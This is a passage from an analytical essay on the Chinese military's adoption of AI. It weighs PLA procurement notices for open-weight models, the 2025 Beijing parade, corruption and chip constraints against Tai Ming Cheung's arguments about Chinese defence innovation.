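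He also thinks the PLA is better at deciding what it needs for a known mission than at predicting what a new technology will make possible. A planner who wants to hit an aircraft carrier can work out what capabilities that requires. Requirements for a language model are much harder to write because nobody knows what the next one will be able to do.

Open-weight models avoid part of this problem. Their developers publish the numerical values learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can download a model, adapt it and run it offline. The PLA can therefore experiment with a finished model before deciding what to use it for.

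The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months investigating Chinese open-weight AI models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their main concern was American companies that use the models, such as Airbnb and DoorDash. But the committees' Republican chairmen also examined PLA purchasing records, five of which are described in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026). IANS gives no year for the May and July notices, though they appear to be from 2026.

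| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models to adapt and run on a military office network | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for development work on an "intelligent command information system" | Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May | Models for writing software and building AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax |
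| July 2 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| July 10 | A cyber range, where personnel practice on computer systems, with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | DeepSeek |

These are requests, and the May document was only a call for comments, which normally comes before a purchase. Even after the PLA issues a tender, it may cancel the project, receive no acceptable bid or buy a system that nobody uses. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Their report has a classified annex, so they may know more than they published, but the public evidence is far from proof of AI-assisted attacks.

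The cyber range shows how hard these notices are to interpret. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice in which a military unit in Anhui Province also sought a cyber range with DeepSeek, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The July notice could be for a later stage of the same project, come from a second unit that copied the first one's wording, or be unrelated. If it is the same project, the unit was still trying to buy the range more than a year later.

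Other researchers have found many more notices. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, and treated them as evidence of the PLA's priorities and ambitions. Kania warned the commission in 2023 that Chinese authorities were closing off websites that foreign researchers use, so the notices that remain public may lean toward less sensitive work.

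The best-known research on DeepSeek and the PLA is by Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, who is easily confused with Tai Ming Cheung. Sunny Cheung analyzed several hundred tenders from six months of 2025, according to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2025). Reuters could not verify all of them. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens of procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these documents are a tiny fraction of its purchasing.

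The Jamestown research also found that defense companies had won contracts to develop AI tools and that some trials were under way. This is better evidence than a tender, because a contract means a supplier has agreed to deliver something, and a trial means there is something to test. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) cites a March 2025 *South China Morning Post* report that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek in non-combat roles and was exploring whether it could help in combat. This fits RAND's finding that PLA units were already using AI in their warehouses.

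Civilian AI probably reaches the PLA, at least for office work and support. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that state-owned companies still led in selling AI to the PLA, but that newer suppliers played a substantial role. Some research institutions without well-documented defense ties also won contracts for products with clear military uses. The CSET researchers could not tell whether Beijing's military-civil fusion policy had caused this.

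Open-weight models make the cause even harder to establish, since the PLA can download one without the developer's help or knowledge. It would not need a consortium or a Party commission to do so. Cheung's account of high-level coordination may better explain how China organizes the development of a new missile than how a military hospital gets a chatbot.

The House committees found one possible sign of a closer relationship. People associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees concluded, with "moderate confidence", that the unit had a line of contact with Zhipu, but they did not report what the visitors talked about. The visitors could have been asking for technical support or arranging a joint project, and only a joint project would closely resemble the integration Cheung describes.

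## Weapons on display and the comparison with the United States

### The September 2025 parade

In September 2025, China marked the 80th anniversary of Japan's defeat in the Second World War with a military parade in Beijing. Two months later, Cheung presented the parade as a demonstration of SAMI 2.0, his name for Xi's model of state-led innovation. He argued that China's arms industry was "decisively shifting" from advanced imitation to original innovation in every sector, including nuclear weapons and shipbuilding.

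Cheung singled out four groups of weapons: nuclear missiles, hypersonic and cruise missiles, lasers and air defenses, and uncrewed weapons. In the last group, he named the GJ-11, a combat drone that can accompany crewed aircraft, and the AJX-002, a large underwater drone. He also mentioned various ground vehicles and robots. He did not discuss the software that would control these uncrewed weapons.

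A GJ-11 on a trailer looks the same whether a pilot on the ground steers it, it follows a preprogrammed route, or it can find a target without help. The AJX-002 is even harder to judge. Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so a drone that stays submerged on a long mission has to do much of its own navigation. Spectators could see the drone's size but not whether it could navigate on its own.

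Cheung's footnote for his claim about the parade does little to fill the gap. He cites two military research papers, one on the PLA's ground forces and one on its information operations units, as well as a *Financial Times* news story and a Federation of American Scientists article on the nuclear weapons. All four appeared within weeks of the parade, and, judging by their titles, none is mainly about autonomy.

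The evidence for the ground robots is slightly better. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times said that the PLA had used armed robot dogs from Unitree, a Chinese robotics company, in drills that state media photographed. In November 2024, the PLA also invited bids for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but Reuters could not find out whether anyone had supplied them. The PLA was still looking for robot dogs that could work as a team when it already had ones that could carry weapons, which suggests that the AI was less advanced than the hardware.

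A parade is also poor evidence of originality, because seeing a weapon doesn't reveal whether it came from China's own basic research. Curriden, the RAND analyst, offered the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission a more practical test in 2023, which was whether China can produce weapons that nobody else has. China's anti-ship ballistic missiles pass this test, since China was the first country to deploy one. The drones are more doubtful because the United States has also worked on stealthy combat drones and large underwater drones. The Chinese versions could be original designs, very good efforts to catch up, or some of each.

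The dates don't fit Cheung's argument very well either. He found that a major program takes 11 to 18 years, so a weapon that entered service in 2025 would have begun between 2007 and 2014. But he dates the strongest push for original innovation to the 2020s. The GJ-11 had already appeared in the 2019 parade. The 2025 parade is probably better evidence for the older 995 program than for SAMI 2.0.

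Cheung also judged that the new weapons were ready for full-rate production or close to it. But in *Strengths and Weaknesses of China's Defense Industry and Acquisition System* (2017), he had described how the PLA often puts only one or two of a new aircraft or ship into service, then orders improved versions in small batches until its users are satisfied. The PLA can therefore show a new weapon in a parade years before it has many of them.

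Evidence about combat has to come from sources other than parades, and Cheung told the commission that the PLA has little experience of war. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, drew on interviews with military personnel from countries including the United States, India, Japan and Taiwan who had dealt with Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. They could describe how Chinese crews behave in these encounters, which are closer to combat than a parade is.

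### Why Chinese weapons programs move quickly

Cheung has better reasons than the parade for thinking the Chinese arms industry is strong. He told the commission that weapons development is "amply resourced" and that Xi is closely involved. He also thinks the system benefits from being young. The PLA gave weapons development the same status as its other main departments only in the late 1990s, so the system has accumulated less red tape than the Pentagon's.

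In the 2017 paper, Cheung explained that managers speed up the PLA's favorite projects by overlapping development, testing and early production, and sometimes by skipping a step. Senior leaders provide money and remove bureaucratic obstacles, but they also interfere and demand more reports. American researchers had found that support from the top was the most important factor in fast U.S. programs too, so this advantage isn't unique to authoritarian states. Still, an American vice admiral admitted in 2011 that U.S. intelligence had been "pretty consistent" in underestimating how soon Chinese weapons would be ready.

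Cheung attributed much of this speed to absorption, since somebody else has already found a design that works. Curriden similarly summed up China's usual approach to weapons requirements as "we'll have what he's having." Cheung warned that original innovation would be much riskier and would affect the cost and pace of Chinese programs.

This is a problem for Cheung's argument about the parade. If the arms industry has switched to original innovation, its speed over the past twenty years is a poor guide to the next twenty. In 2025, he praised the originality of the weapons and the productivity of the pipeline but did not return to his earlier warning.

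Drones also fit his top-down explanation less well than missiles do. Curriden told the commission that the PLA had decided it needed to disrupt American carrier operations and then paid for missile development for decades. With drones, private companies made impressive products and the PLA tried to adopt them. Kania said at the same hearing that the PLA had embraced drones widely and had even explored using small ground vehicles from DJI, the consumer drone company, in urban combat.

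Military AI probably resembles drones more than missiles in this respect, because so much of the technology comes from private companies. Xi's attention may be less useful for military AI. Curriden thought too much government control could even damage the companies the PLA wants to learn from.

### Problems inside the system

Original innovation needs basic research, on which China has long spent relatively little. Cheung wrote in *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization* (2023), his testimony to the commission, that basic research made up about 6 percent of China's national research spending in 2020 and that the target for 2025 was 8 percent. His figures for other countries, from 2016 and 2017, were 13 percent in Japan, 17 percent in the United States and 21 percent in France.

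China also planned to increase its total research spending by 7 percent a year. If it met both targets, its spending on basic research would grow by about 87 percent in five years, close to the doubling that Cheung thought possible. Basic research's share of total research spending would still be less than half of the American share. Cheung thought the defense sector had probably begun investing in basic research earlier than civilian industry, because Western sanctions had restricted its access to foreign technology since the end of the 1980s.

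A shortage of basic research may matter less for AI than for jet engines. Curriden told the commission that many fundamental advances in AI were public, and that the key was often who could turn them into military capabilities. If so, the defense sector's poor record of turning research into products is a more serious handicap.

Some of that record comes from central planning. China inherited much of its weapons development process from the Soviet Union, and Cheung told the commission that the process still carries "historical baggage". In 2017, he described a system in which military officials give orders, threaten companies and write rules about what companies do instead of judging how well their products perform. That is a bad way to buy AI, because an inspector could confirm that a company had held every required review without learning whether its image-recognition software works in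 fog.

The big state-owned arms companies also face little competition, so they have less reason to give the PLA what it wants. Cheung testified that reformers were trying to introduce more competition and deal with monopolies and corruption under the 14th Five-Year Plan, but he did not say how well this was going.

The corruption investigations have since reached General Zhang Youxia, a central figure in Cheung's account, who ran the PLA's weapons acquisition system from 2012 to 2017. In 2014, Zhang said that institutions had replaced money and technology as the main bottleneck, and that without reform, future progress "may just be empty talk." By 2023 he was executive vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Cheung described him as the person Xi entrusted with the most critical weapons programs. In November 2025, Cheung counted Zhang among four Politburo members with backgrounds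 in defense technology, whose promotion he saw as a sign of the sector's growing power. Two months later, China's defense ministry announced that Zhang was under investigation for suspected serious violations of discipline and law.

The industry ministry, which oversees the defense industry, has had similar trouble. Jin Zhuanglong became minister in 2022 after a corruption investigation into his predecessor. Jin lost the job at the end of 2024, reportedly because of suspected corruption.

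These cases don't prove that any particular weapon is defective. Xi can use corruption charges to remove people he distrusts, and honest replacements might eventually run the programs better. But a system that relies on a few powerful patrons is likely to slow down when they lose power, and their successors have good reason not to tell Xi that something isn't working. Cheung warned in *Book Talk* (2022), an interview for his institute's podcast, that Xi's power was creating an "echo chamber" with few checks on Xi's mistakes.

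### Chokepoints and chips

Of these weaknesses, dependence on foreign technology affects AI most directly. The 35 "chokepoint" technologies on the 2018 newspaper list included semiconductors, the photolithography machines used to make them, computer operating systems and high-strength stainless steel. Chinese media counted 14 remaining in 2023, which implies that China had dealt with 60 percent of the list. But a type of steel counts as much as a photolithography machine in that percentage, and the last few items may well be the hardest.

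Cheung also cites a 2019 study by the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which is more useful because it separates large gaps from very large ones. The academy found that China was behind the world's leaders in 15 of 26 industrial sectors. The gap was "large" in ten and, in Cheung's translation, "significant" in the other five. The Chinese phrase for those five is closer to "huge", so they are the worst cases. A later assessment forecast how far China would catch up by 2030. These are the sectors that matter most for autonomous weapons:

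| Sector | Gap in the 2019 study | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | Huge | Still behind |
| Operating systems and industrial software | Huge | Still behind |
| Core information equipment for intelligent manufacturing | Huge | Still behind |
| Aircraft engines | Huge | Still behind |
| Robots | Large | Among the world's advanced countries |
| High-end machine tools | Large | Among the world's advanced countries |

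Cheung dates the forecast to 2023, but his footnote cites an article from March 2021. His footnote for the 2019 study cites one from November 2023, so he probably swapped the two footnotes. If he didn't, the forecast is two years older than he says.

On this forecast, China could be making excellent robots in 2030 while its chips and operating systems still lag. The lag already seems to affect the PLA. In November 2026, a U.S. commission said that China's military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. The PLA would have less reason to want them if Chinese chips were as good. The report does not give the number of these chips, if any, that the PLA has.

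A shortage of advanced chips would also be more likely to hold back the PLA's largest AI models than its drones. Developers need thousands of powerful processors to train a large language model, but a drone can run a small image-recognition program on a fairly modest chip.

### Cheung's verdict on the race

In November 2025, Cheung concluded that China still had "a long way to go" before it caught up with the United States in strategic technology overall. He thought it was beginning to catch up in some areas, and gave nuclear fusion, quantum computing and communications, hypersonics and high-performance computing as examples. He did not include AI among these examples, but that doesn't mean he thought China was failing to catch up in it.

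Three years earlier, in the 2022 interview, Cheung had also named AI as one of China's "pockets of excellence", along with supercomputers, quantum technology and space. He added that China's strength in AI was its ability to use information, not necessarily the technology itself. He thought China was half a generation to a generation behind the leaders in most other fields, and he called the United States "far more innovative".

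Cheung was still fairly confident about the American position after Xi began a third term that autumn. He concluded in a talk that the United States kept an overall strategic advantage, according to a summary by SMA, a research program that supports the U.S. military. He argued that China's top-down government limited innovation in its private sector.

Cheung's view of who is ahead has therefore changed little, but he has become more worried that the United States will squander its lead. In 2025, he wrote that if the Trump administration's cuts to research continued, China might catch up and move ahead "sooner rather than later." He cited an analysis showing that proposed federal science funding for 2026 was 22 percent lower than the year before. Congress decides how much to spend, so the figure reflects what the administration wanted and may differ from what laboratories lost.

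He did not estimate how much time the cuts would save China. He thought China still needed one to two decades to build a world-class system of original innovation, which means 2035 to 2045 at the earliest. Ten bad budgets over that period could do serious damage, though a single one would probably make little difference.

His claim that China is "beginning" to catch up also seems too cautious for two of the fields he lists, hypersonics and supercomputing. Kevin Pollpeter of CNA told the commission in 2023 that China had already surpassed the United States in hypersonics, and Cheung himself had said in 2022 that China had some of the world's fastest supercomputers. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) describes a rapid push to integrate AI into China's military modernization, though China could still be behind the United States in that field.

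Some Chinese military researchers seem worried about the American lead. Stanciuc reported in November 2026 that Chris Buckley of *The New York Times* had reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found fears that AI would help U.S. forces find, track and destroy China's nuclear missiles. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote that the United States could cut the time it needs to make a nuclear decision from 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. China has about 620 warheads, and its deterrent depends on enough of them surviving a first strike to hit back.

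These fears are a poor measure of the gap in AI. The United States has around 1,800 warheads deployed, so China would have more to fear from better missile-hunting even if both countries had equally good AI. Military researchers also have an incentive to emphasize threats that justify more funding. Still, the studies are useful evidence of how China's specialists see American capabilities, and they are hard to reconcile with the confidence displayed at the parade.

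The fears also fit Cheung's argument that perceived threats drive Chinese weapons development. China has spread out its nuclear forces, building about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. It is also testing AI that could help its missiles evade defenses.

### His advice to Washington

In his 2023 testimony, Cheung recommended that the Pentagon set up a center within its research and engineering office to study Chinese defense research. The Navy, the Air Force and the National Defense University already had centers on the Chinese military, but he thought Americans had very little expertise in how China develops its weapons. Under questioning, he added that a civilian department, perhaps Commerce, should have a more open counterpart to study commercial technology. Curriden liked the idea of a Pentagon center and suggested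 it could look for ways to exploit China's dependence on imports.

The proposal would benefit Cheung's own field, but it is sensible. Much of the public evidence on Chinese military AI consists of tenders, journal articles and state media reports, and interpreting them requires people who know both Chinese and the technology. The civilian center might be the more useful of the two for AI, since so much of the relevant work happens in private companies.

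In November 2025, Cheung made a more ambitious recommendation. He wanted a national science and technology organization with a head of cabinet rank, because too many departments were competing over policy and the White House science office was small and low in the hierarchy. His model was Vannevar Bush, who led American military research during the Second World War. Cheung said the United States did not need to copy China's centralized system, and he credited the American bottom-up approach with great success.

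Giving the director of the White House science office a cabinet seat might not change much. President Biden did so in 2021, and four years later Cheung still found the office weak. A more powerful science chief could coordinate the departments better, but would still need the president and Congress to fund the research.
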